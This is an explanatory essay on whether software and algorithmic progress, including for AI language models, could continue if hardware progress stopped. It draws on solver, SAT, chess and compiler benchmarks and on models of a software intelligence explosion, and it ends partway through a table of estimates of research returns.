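# Whether software progress can continue independently of hardware progress

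## What hardware and software progress are, and what it would mean for hardware to stop

What a computer can do depends on the machine and on the programs it runs. Both have improved for as long as computers have existed, usually together, so people seldom ask which one made a given task faster. A laptop today plans a delivery route faster than a 1990 office computer did, both because its chip does far more arithmetic each second and because mathematicians have found methods that reach the same answer with less arithmetic.

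Developers of AI language models, which learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next, have added computing power and improved their methods at the same time. A shortage of chips, electricity or money, or a law, could one day stop computing power from growing. It has therefore become a practical question whether the methods would keep improving without that growth. Some researchers expect that they would, driven by human ingenuity and increasingly by AI systems that do research. Others suspect that much of the apparent improvement in software is a by-product of larger computers. Deciding between these views requires a few definitions and two short formulas.

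### Hardware progress and software progress

Hardware progress can mean better chips or more chips. Better chips give more computation per dollar or per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls computation per dollar "price performance" and measures it in FLOP per dollar, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The best-known trend is Moore's law, which OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* takes to mean that a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, though it adds that the actual price trend had recently slowed. Making more chips increases the world's total computing power even if the chips are no better than last year's.

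The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster than hardware has improved. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. Hardware performance that doubled every two years would account for only a factor of 8 over those six years. By that estimate, nearly all the rest came from spending more money and learning to make many chips work together on one job.

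Software progress means better results from the same hardware. It comes from better algorithms, better implementation or better data.

A better algorithm reaches the answer in fewer steps. Suppose someone wants to sort a million names alphabetically. The simplest sorting methods take a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length, about a trillion here. Quicksort, from the early 1960s, picks one name, puts all earlier names on one side of it and all later names on the other, and then repeats this on each side. Its average number of steps grows as n log n, which is roughly 20 million for this list, or 50,000 times fewer. For a list of ten names, it would take about a third as many steps as the simplest methods.

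Better implementation carries out the same method with less waste. When an update moves video decoding from a phone's main processor to its dedicated video circuit, the same film plays but the battery lasts longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Flash Attention, a way of organising one step of a language model's work that saves time and energy without changing the number of operations.

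Better data helps wherever a program relies on information about the world. A navigation app with a corrected map finds shorter routes on the same phone with the same route-finding code. Language models rely on data more than most programs do, since they learn everything from their training text. Their developers work hard to filter out junk and write better examples. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) that better data may account for most of the recent gains. If so, "algorithmic progress", the usual name for software progress in AI, is somewhat misleading.

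### What the compute is for, and what loss measures

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

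A company that trains such models also uses experiment compute, the computing power researchers need to test new training methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI laboratories often give a large part of their compute to experiments. Its equations separate experiment compute from training compute and from inference compute, which is used to run a finished model. Experiments can take a lot of compute because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the surest way to find out is to train a large model.

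The standard measure of the result is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Researchers then give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. Some authors call the same quantity log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, as *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains for general readers. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes pretraining as building a compressor. This is equivalent because the better one can predict a text, the less space it takes to store.

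Loss figures are comparable only when measured on the same text, since some texts are easier to predict than others. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models on the same fixed sample of OpenAI's code.

Loss falls slowly as compute rises. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), build on a formula of this shape:

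L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, with one widely used set of constants, halving the gap between L and L₀ takes about 90 times more compute. A small drop in loss can therefore represent a very large saving in compute, so researchers usually convert software gains into compute before comparing them.

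### Effective compute and the compute-equivalent gain

The translation starts from effective compute:

E = A × C

C is training compute and A is a software efficiency factor, set to 1 for the methods of some reference year. If today's methods need a tenth of the compute to reach the same result as the reference year's methods, A is 10, and a run of 10^24 FLOP today is equivalent to a run of 10^25 FLOP in the reference year. OpenAI compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation. Cunningham and colleagues offer one way to estimate A. By their figures, algorithmic progress had by 2026 cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

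The compute-equivalent gain applies the same idea to a single new method. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) for techniques that improve a model after its main training. They searched published results for cases where a smaller model with the technique outperformed a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

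A ratio of that kind holds for one pair of models. Gundlach and colleagues turned it into a function, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(100) = 4, the new method does with 25 units what the old one did with 100. f has no value where the old method's performance has levelled off and no finite amount of compute would let it catch up. A function allows the gain to change with scale, as in this made-up example.

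| Compute with the old method, C | Constant gain, f(C) | Compute the new method needs | Growing gain, f(C) | Compute the new method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2,500 | 16 | 625 |

Someone who tested both new methods only at C = 100 could not tell them apart. On a graph of capability against log compute, a constant gain shifts the line to the left, while a growing gain makes it steeper. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls methods with growing gains compute-dependent, and says they may be worse than their predecessors at small scale. Quicksort behaves similarly, with list length in place of compute.

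If the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−α) under the old method and as C^(−α′) under the new one, then f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α/α′). If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every C. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows with C for as long as both formulas hold. Gundlach and colleagues found a growing gain when they compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. They measured a gain of 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one.

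For a method with growing gain, the A in E = A × C depends on C. In the right-hand columns of the table, a laboratory that uses 25 units of compute on the new method gets the same result as 100 units on the old one, so A is 4. If it later uses 625 units, A is 16. Its measured software efficiency has quadrupled because it bought more computers, without any new ideas. Anyone who attributes the rise in A to new inventions will therefore be too optimistic about software progress after the laboratory stops buying computers.

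Distillation causes a different problem. Developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model reaches a given level of performance with very little compute. Epoch AI points out that the definition of effective compute partly breaks down here. Somebody had to train the large model first, and distillation does not let a developer with the largest available budget reach higher capabilities than before. Under E = A × C, software that saves compute at a known level of performance often also makes a new level reachable, but not always.

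### A worked example: AlexNet

AlexNet was a neural network for recognising photographs, and its success in 2012 set off the modern wave of interest in the field. It learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The version that Hernandez and Brown trained had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They then took later network designs, mostly from public code, and trained each one until it matched that accuracy. To find the total operations each training run took, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the collection and by the number of passes.

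The best design of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes over the training data and half as many operations per pass. Because this figure counts operations, it excludes savings from better implementation, such as lower-precision arithmetic and fuller use of the chip. Better data played no part either, since all the models were trained on ImageNet. The 44-fold reduction therefore comes almost entirely from better algorithms.

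The number is less certain than it looks, though. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. But Hernandez and Brown did little to tune the newer networks to reach AlexNet's level quickly, and more tuning could only have increased the gain. They did make one small change, a smoother schedule for the learning rate (the size of the steps in which a network adjusts itself), and it often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

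Over the same seven years, Moore's law (two-year doubling) made computation about 11 times cheaper. This is in addition to the 44-fold reduction from software, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, regardless of their price. The cost of training is the number of operations times the price of each, so it fell by 44 × 11, or about 480-fold. If the job cost $1,000 in 2012, the old method on 2019 hardware would cost about $91, the new method at 2012 prices about $23, and the new method on 2019 hardware about $2.

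Figures in dollars combine hardware and software progress. In a public contest to train a more accurate image classifier, which Hernandez and Brown also discuss, entrants cut the training cost from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year. Better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware all contributed to this 184-fold drop. We can't tell from the total how much of it would have happened if hardware had stopped improving.

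Multiplying the hardware and software factors gives the total gain but doesn't show what caused either one. Researchers may have found the 44-fold saving by running thousands of experiments on ever cheaper chips. In that case, a halt in hardware progress would have made the saving smaller, even though the two factors would still multiply and neither would contain the other.

Hernandez and Brown also multiply the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018, which gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, and they think 25 is probably too low. They apply a gain measured at AlexNet's scale to far larger runs and to tasks other than image recognition. This is justified only if f(C) is roughly constant, which they could not establish from their data.

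### Three ways hardware could stop

"Hardware stops" can mean that chips stop improving, that the stock of computing power stays fixed, or that the size of a single training run is capped. Software progress might be quite different in each case.

If chip technology stalls, factories will keep making the same chips and companies will keep installing more of them. C and experiment compute will keep rising for as long as someone pays for the chips and electricity. Spending drove most of the growth in compute between 2012 and 2018, so software researchers might notice little at first. But budgets cannot grow by a factor of tens of thousands every six years, and without cheaper computation, compute would eventually grow only as fast as budgets.

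A fixed stock of chips is more restrictive. New chips only replace worn-out ones, and any compute used for experiments is unavailable for training or serving customers. Software gains partly offset this, because a method that halves the compute needed for a test lets researchers run two. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model the problem in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their equations, the growth of A depends on experiment compute and on how much harder new ideas become to find. If experiment compute stays constant, A still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year if ideas do get harder to find. This result depends on their assumption that compute, not research labour, limits progress. They acknowledge that the assumption rules out a world in which AI researchers speed up software on their own. People who think good ideas are the scarce input will expect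 a milder slowdown.

With a fixed stock of chips, the largest training run can still grow for a while. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Barnett, separates the total operations a project uses from its hardware capacity, the number of operations its chips can do per second. A fixed stock limits capacity, but a developer can still double the operations in a run by running it for twice as long or by taking chips away from other work. Neither method can be repeated for many doublings.

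A cap on the size of training runs has the opposite effect. A law might forbid runs above a certain number of operations while companies keep buying chips, or a researcher might hold C constant to see what software alone contributes. The number of experiments can grow, but none may exceed the cap. Methods whose gain is the same at every scale help as much as before, while a method whose gain grows with scale delivers only the gain it has at the cap. Methods of this second kind may also be harder to discover, since, as Gundlach and colleagues observe, they can look unremarkable until someone tries them at a scale that the cap forbids.

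Cunningham and colleagues give a simple model of the extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where T is training compute, so better algorithms (a higher A) always help. In their model, capability instead equals min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect.

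They also give a reason to doubt that a capped world would look like this. Developers may have found methods that help at large scale because they were building at large scale and had little reason to look for others. Under a lasting cap, researchers would have a strong incentive to search for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Past software gains may therefore be a poor guide to progress under a cap, because the people who made them expected to have more compute the next year.

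## The view that software improves by itself: the record of solvers, chess programs and compilers

Ordinary computing has a longer record than AI, and researchers can test parts of it directly by running old and new programs on the same machine. People who expect software to improve regardless of hardware progress usually start from this record. They see a better method as a piece of mathematics. They think finding it depends more on thought than on chips and that, once found, it works on the computers people already own.

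A clear example dates from 1971. Many programs keep data in a binary search tree, in which the computer goes left or right at each entry until it finds the right one. Some arrangements of the tree make searches faster than others. Finding the best arrangement of 100 entries by trying them all would take more steps than any computer could ever carry out, however much chips improved. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) recounts that Donald Knuth found a method whose steps grow only with the cube of the number of entries, n, which is about a million steps for 100 entries. In the same year, Hu and Tucker reduced this to n log n, or several hundred. No exact method since then has had a better growth rate.

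### The 43-million-fold benchmark

The best-known number supporting this view comes from linear programming, a method for finding the quantities that give the lowest cost or highest profit when all the limits are simple sums. A bakery might use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to make, given its flour and oven hours. Airlines and power companies use programs called solvers for such problems with millions of quantities.

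In 2010 the US president's council of science advisers wrote that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its example came from Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. In 2003 it took about a minute, 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000.

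The 82-year figure is an extrapolation, almost certainly from an experiment by Robert Bixby, who created the solver CPLEX. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby 2015) describes a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a then-modern PC, and it finished after 29.8 days. On the same kind of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, which is 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for the slower computers of 1988, gives almost exactly 82 years. Bixby adds that the algorithm was the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, so the gain apparently came from refining a method that was already 40 years old.

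The experiment looks sound, but it covers only one, unusual problem. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, summarise Bixby's wider surveys, in which CPLEX became only 2.3 times faster on average across 677 linear programs between 1997 and 2001. The production-planning model became about 91 times faster between the 1997 and 2003 versions. Its size is part of the reason, since models with more than 500,000 rows also became over 20 times faster by 2001. For linear programming as a whole, over roughly the same era as Grötschel's estimate, Bixby estimated a 1,000-fold speedup from algorithms and another 1,000-fold from machines. By that estimate, algorithms contributed as much as hardware rather than 43 times as much, which is still a remarkable record for software.

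### Problems that need whole numbers

Software has gained even more on mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. A solver begins by ignoring that requirement. If the answer includes 3.5 trucks, it splits the problem into one branch with at most 3 trucks and another with at least 4, and solves both. It drops a branch if the best answer there, even allowing fractions, is worse than a whole-number answer it has already found. This method, branch-and-bound, dates from 1960. Later solvers also simplify the problem beforehand and add constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

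Bixby gives a small example that a faster machine would not help solve. The task is to find whole numbers x and y, negative ones allowed, that make x + y as large as possible while 2x + 2y is at most 1. Branch-and-bound alone never finishes, because every split leaves a branch in which x + y could still be ½, with one number a bit lower and the other a bit higher. A line of arithmetic before the search solves the problem. Since x + y is a whole number no greater than ½, it is at most 0. Bixby found the same problem in a customer's model with only 51 variables, where the solver had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million branches.

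Bixby measures the total gain by multiplying the speed-ups between successive versions of CPLEX and then of Gurobi, a newer solver from a company he co-founded. He gets a factor of 1.1 million between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware gains. Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, cites an updated figure of 6.5 million by 2023. Bixby also calculates that modern software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a modern machine.

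There are reasons to doubt the exact size of these figures. Hernandez and Brown note that Gurobi's chief executive designed and analysed the benchmark behind the best-known series of solver gains, and had an incentive to show large ones. The method of calculation matters even more. For the CPLEX versions of 1991 and 2007, multiplying the speed-ups between successive versions gives a total of 29,530. Andrea Lodi compared the same two versions directly and, as Koch and colleagues report, found an average speed-up of 67.9. The direct figure is probably too low, because researchers customarily count an unfinished run as if it had ended at the time limit, and the 1991 version finished only 15% of the problems in time, against 67% for the 2007 version. Still, the two methods differ by a factor of more than 400, so the speed-ups in the millions are best read as evidence of large gains, not as precise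 measurements.

The largest single jump in solver performance came in 1998 and seems to have owed little to new machines or new ideas. Gurobi's *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future Part 2* credits two developers, Ed Rothberg and Zonghao Gu, who went through 30 years of published research that commercial solvers had ignored and built much of it into CPLEX 6.5. On this account, a lack of people to implement existing ideas had limited progress. That supports the case for independent software progress, though a backlog can be used up only once, and faster machines may have made some of the old ideas practical.

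### Solvers from 2001 and 2020 on one machine

Koch and colleagues, who include a solver developer, made a more careful comparison. They ran the leading commercial solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern PC. For each problem they kept the fastest old time and the fastest new time, because the solvers' relative speeds vary so much between problems that a user would want the best one for their own. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran unchanged old code on both an 870-megahertz Pentium III and the modern PC.

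| Speed-up, about 2001 to 2020 | From hardware | From algorithms | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Mixed-integer programs | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

The factor of 50 is equivalent to 22% a year for 20 years. It covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both generations could solve within a day. Of the 240 problems in a standard collection from 2017, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours on the modern PC. The new solvers needed 104 seconds on average for those 149. Koch and colleagues chose not to include such failures in a single speed-up figure, because the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of how much time to count for each one. On the 2017 collection, counting each failure as one hour gives a factor of 37, and counting it as 24 hours gives 335. With a heavy penalty for failures, the factor reaches 8,125.

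Faster hardware would have helped the old solvers with few of the problems they failed to solve. Only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours, so a machine 12 times faster would have brought just 14 more within a two-hour limit. According to Koch and colleagues, a better algorithm typically first makes a hard problem solvable, then algorithms and hardware both reduce the solving time, and once the problem is easy, only hardware reduces it further.

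Their study also comes closer than most to the situation in which hardware stops improving. By 2020, they write, extra speed from hardware had "gone mostly stale" for these solvers, while every new release still brought significant algorithmic gains. Chips were by then improving mainly by adding cores, which let a solver explore more branches at once. The best new methods reduce the number of branches, sometimes to none, and extra cores then help little. The 22% is an average over the whole period, so it doesn't show whether software kept improving at the same pace towards the end. Koch and colleagues say that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last.

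Some of the software gain also depended on new hardware. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, while most of the old ones used one, and the study counts the benefit as algorithmic. That part of the gain would disappear on a single-core machine from 2001. More memory also helped. In 2008 researchers published a linear program with 29 million variables that no solver could handle. The method that eventually worked needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, far more than the four gigabytes a 32-bit program can address. CPLEX solved the problem in 2009 after 139 days, and later software on an 88-core machine took 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues consider the move to 64-bit computing the main advance for linear programs and see little theoretical progress on them. More recently, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), solvers have made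 further gains on linear programs by using graphics processors, which none of the leading solvers did in 2020.

Koch and colleagues could not test the new solvers on the old computer because no current version runs on a 32-bit machine. Bixby's 400-fold advantage for new software on a 1991 computer is therefore a calculation, and testing it would require rewriting the software.

### The time leap test

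A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for a setting that meets them all, or proves that none exists. Chip designers use such solvers to check circuits for errors. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) swapped the hardware of old and new solvers, running three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem and 512 megabytes of memory, about as much as a good computer had around 2002. They chose a set of 200 problems that was neither trivial for the new solvers nor hopeless for the old ones.

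| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Any of these old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Any of these new solvers | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old computer and old software on the new computer each solved 124 problems. Individually, the new solvers did somewhat better, averaging 94 problems against 80 for the old ones. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. From a baseline of 87 problems, either kind of progress alone added 37, and the two together added 111. Progress in software and hardware evidently increased the gain from the other, although the exact numbers depend on how many problems of each difficulty the set contains.

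MapleSat19 is hard to reconcile with the view that software improves by itself. It won the main SAT contest of 2019 and solved more problems than any other solver on the 2019 computer. On the 1999 computer, however, it solved 77, while MiniSat, a solver from 2008, solved 84. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation but suspect that MapleSat19's data structures and tuning suit modern chips. CaDiCal, also from 2019, lost much less on the older computer.

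They also ran a set of solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without hardware tricks. His version of the method from the early 1960s solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one. His version of the method that took over around 2000 solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. The newer method solved more problems even on the old computer, and it was the only one of the two that benefited from 20 years of hardware progress.

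Fichte and colleagues excluded an important group of SAT problems, the many recent ones they considered too large to run on the old hardware. Their result therefore applies to problems that a computer from 1999 could fit in memory.

### Chess

Chess programs allow a similar comparison, but the result depends on the level of play. Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, could have matched Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion, with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. Over the same two decades, the cost of computation fell by far more than a factor of 1,000. At that level of play, hardware progress therefore mattered much more than software progress.

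The comparison favors software if the aim is to play as well as the best chess program of 2015. An unchanged chess program needs many times more computation for each further step in strength, so in practice no amount of extra hardware would have brought Fritz to that level. The same was true of the integer programs that none of the old solvers could solve. Better software tends to look indispensable for new tasks, even when its gains on old ones look modest.

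Stockfish also beats older programs when both run on the same old hardware, provided the hardware has enough memory to load Stockfish. Version 8 allows a fairer test than later versions, which contain a neural network that developers trained with large amounts of computation. A test that counts only the computation used during play would leave out that training.

### How typical these cases are

Solvers and chess programs are famous partly because they improved so much. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at a wider range of software and estimated that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades (a player rated 50 points higher scores about 57% on average), and hardware seemed to account for around half of that. The split was similar for Go and physics simulations.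 Mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed each year, while the gain in the SAT competitions was only 5 to 15% a year. For factoring large numbers, Grace could not separate the effects of algorithms and hardware.

Grace warns that such evidence is biased towards success. Reports on simulation may feature algorithms picked for their fast improvement in order to make a point, and surveys of SAT solvers in which the problems were chosen afterwards found much faster progress than the competitions did. She trusts competitions more because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. AI Impacts notes that her findings stop in 2013, before most of the recent progress in machine learning.

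Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid the selection problem, objecting that the presidential advisers had drawn a general conclusion from linear solvers alone. They went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and listed every important problem for which exact algorithms exist. They found 113 families of algorithms, such as those for sorting or finding the shortest path. For each family, they recorded every discovery that made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with input size. They compared the average yearly improvement with that of processors between 1978 and 2017.

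| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

Just under half the algorithm families improved little or not at all, in some cases because the known algorithm was already the best possible. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one whose running time grows far more slowly, as Knuth did with search trees. Progress comes in rare jumps, with an average of 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades.

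Sherry and Thompson measure progress by counting steps on paper, so their measure doesn't depend directly on any computer. It depends on hardware indirectly, through the size of the problem. People work on a billion items only if they have a machine that can store and process them, and the table shows that the same discoveries bring much smaller gains at a thousand. If hardware stopped improving, problem sizes would eventually stop growing, and new algorithms would have to bring gains at the sizes people had already reached. However, the study misses much of what made solvers better. It leaves out approximate methods and techniques that speed up typical cases without changing the worst case, and techniques of the second kind make up almost all of a modern mixed-integer solver.

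### Compilers

Compilers are the weakest case for software progress. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for the chip, and researchers have worked since the 1950s on making the translated programs run faster. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, roughly estimated that programs ran about four times faster with the compiler's optimisations switched on than with them off. If that gain represented 36 years of research, compilers had doubled program speed every 18 years, or about 4% a year, while hardware was improving by roughly 60% a year. This became known as Proebsting's law. It is partly a joke, and it compares two settings of one compiler instead of an old compiler with a new one.

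Koch and colleagues also conclude that the compiler's effect on speed "seems small". The part of CPLEX that solves network-flow problems seems to have stayed essentially the same between the 2000 and 2019 versions, since both take exactly the same number of iterations. The two versions were equally fast on the same computer, despite the many years of compiler development between them.

The reason is probably that a compiler has to keep to the method the programmer chose. It can make a slow sorting method run faster, but it won't usually replace it with quicksort. Programmers who rewrite slow code by hand can speed it up far more.

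### What the developers were working with

Like the AlexNet comparison, these tests do not show how much computing power people needed to find the better methods. Bixby's comparison of CPLEX versions used 1,852 problems with a limit of 30,000 seconds each, so a full test of one version could take up to 643 days of machine time. Developers who test their ideas on anything like that scale need many fast computers. With machines 20 times slower, they would have had to test fewer ideas or use easier problems. Some people explain the similar rates of hardware and software progress by saying that faster machines let researchers try more ideas.

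That explanation fits the tuning of a modern solver better than it fits Knuth's 1971 result, which he could prove on paper. The 1998 version of CPLEX falls in between, since its ideas were up to 30 years old but its developers still had to find out which combinations worked. In all these fields, computers kept getting better while people improved the programs, even when newer chips had become less useful, as they had for solvers around 2020. So the large gains on fixed machines are real, but nobody has seen how many of them people would have found if their own machines had stayed the same.

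## The view that AI researchers could drive software progress on fixed hardware

If an AI system can do AI research, better software lets the same chips do more research, which may produce still better software. By contrast, people had to find each improvement to chess programs, solvers and compilers, and the improved programs were of little use in finding the next one.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI systems can do every task in AI research and that hardware then stops growing. The systems improve AI software, which provides more and better AI researchers, and these improve the software further. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating in a software intelligence explosion, but if it is too weak, progress slows down, which Eth and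 Davidson call a fizzle. They don't expect hardware to stop growing in reality, but they hold it constant to examine whether software progress could keep accelerating by itself. The acceleration that Cotra and Denain describe for 2026 would be at most an early stage of this loop, since people still took part in the research and computing power was still growing.

### How software turns into researchers

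Training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a developer with enough chips to train a leading model could then use them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected many millions within a few years. The number of copies rises with training compute. By a common rule, the best use of 100 times more training compute is to make the model about 10 times larger and train it on about 10 times more text. Each copy then takes about 10 times more compute to run, so 100 times the hardware can run about 10 times as many copies.

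Copies of an AI researcher can do far less research than their number suggests. The first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, until better software reduced the thinking required.

On fixed chips, an intelligence explosion requires AI to become more efficient at research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Gains in capability alone cannot sustain an explosion, because developers would have to spread the same chips over more tasks without gaining any more automated researchers.

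Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an imaginary research field. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and even an endless series of them would take only eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of 2 with each doubling, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

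### The model and two worked cases

Two formulas describe the same loop in general:

A ∝ R^r

dR/dt ∝ A

A is software efficiency, measured here by how much research the AI systems can do on the fixed chips. R is the total research effort put into the software to date, and r is the returns to software research. In the second formula, new effort arrives in proportion to A because AI systems do all the work. If an improvement makes the AI researchers smarter instead of reducing the compute they need, Eth and Davidson count it as a doubling of A when it helps research as much as having twice as many copies would.

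To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. The AI systems also supply effort twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

With r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

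| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd doubling | 40 days | 30 days | 27 days |
| 5th doubling | 98 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| 10th doubling | 435 days | 30 days | 11 days |
| Total for ten doublings | 4.4 years | 300 days | 188 days |

With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 275 days. That can't happen, so r must fall at some point. With r = 0.7, efficiency still grows about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with the yearly improvement of leading AI systems at the time they wrote, including gains from hardware. So even a fizzle could bring a year of fast progress after hardware stopped improving.

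The simple model assumes that 10 researchers achieve in one month what one achieves in 10. In practice they duplicate work and wait for each other. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* allows for this with an equation that economists use for research:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

E is the research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. A λ below 1 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β. Since r = λ/β, the condition is again r > 1.

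Crowding changes how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) multiply the time each successive doubling takes by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p combines crowding with the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than experiments. With their middle value of p, 0.3, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last if r = 1.2, and 1.09 times as long if r = 0.7. Both cases are much closer to steady exponential growth than the figures in the table.

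### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort grew in the past, when people did the research. Most estimates come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Measure of efficiency | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | Computation needed for a given strength | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Solving speed | Number of authors |
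| Image recognition | 1.4 | Training compute | Number of authors |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 | Amount of training data | Number of authors |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | Solving speed | Number of authors |

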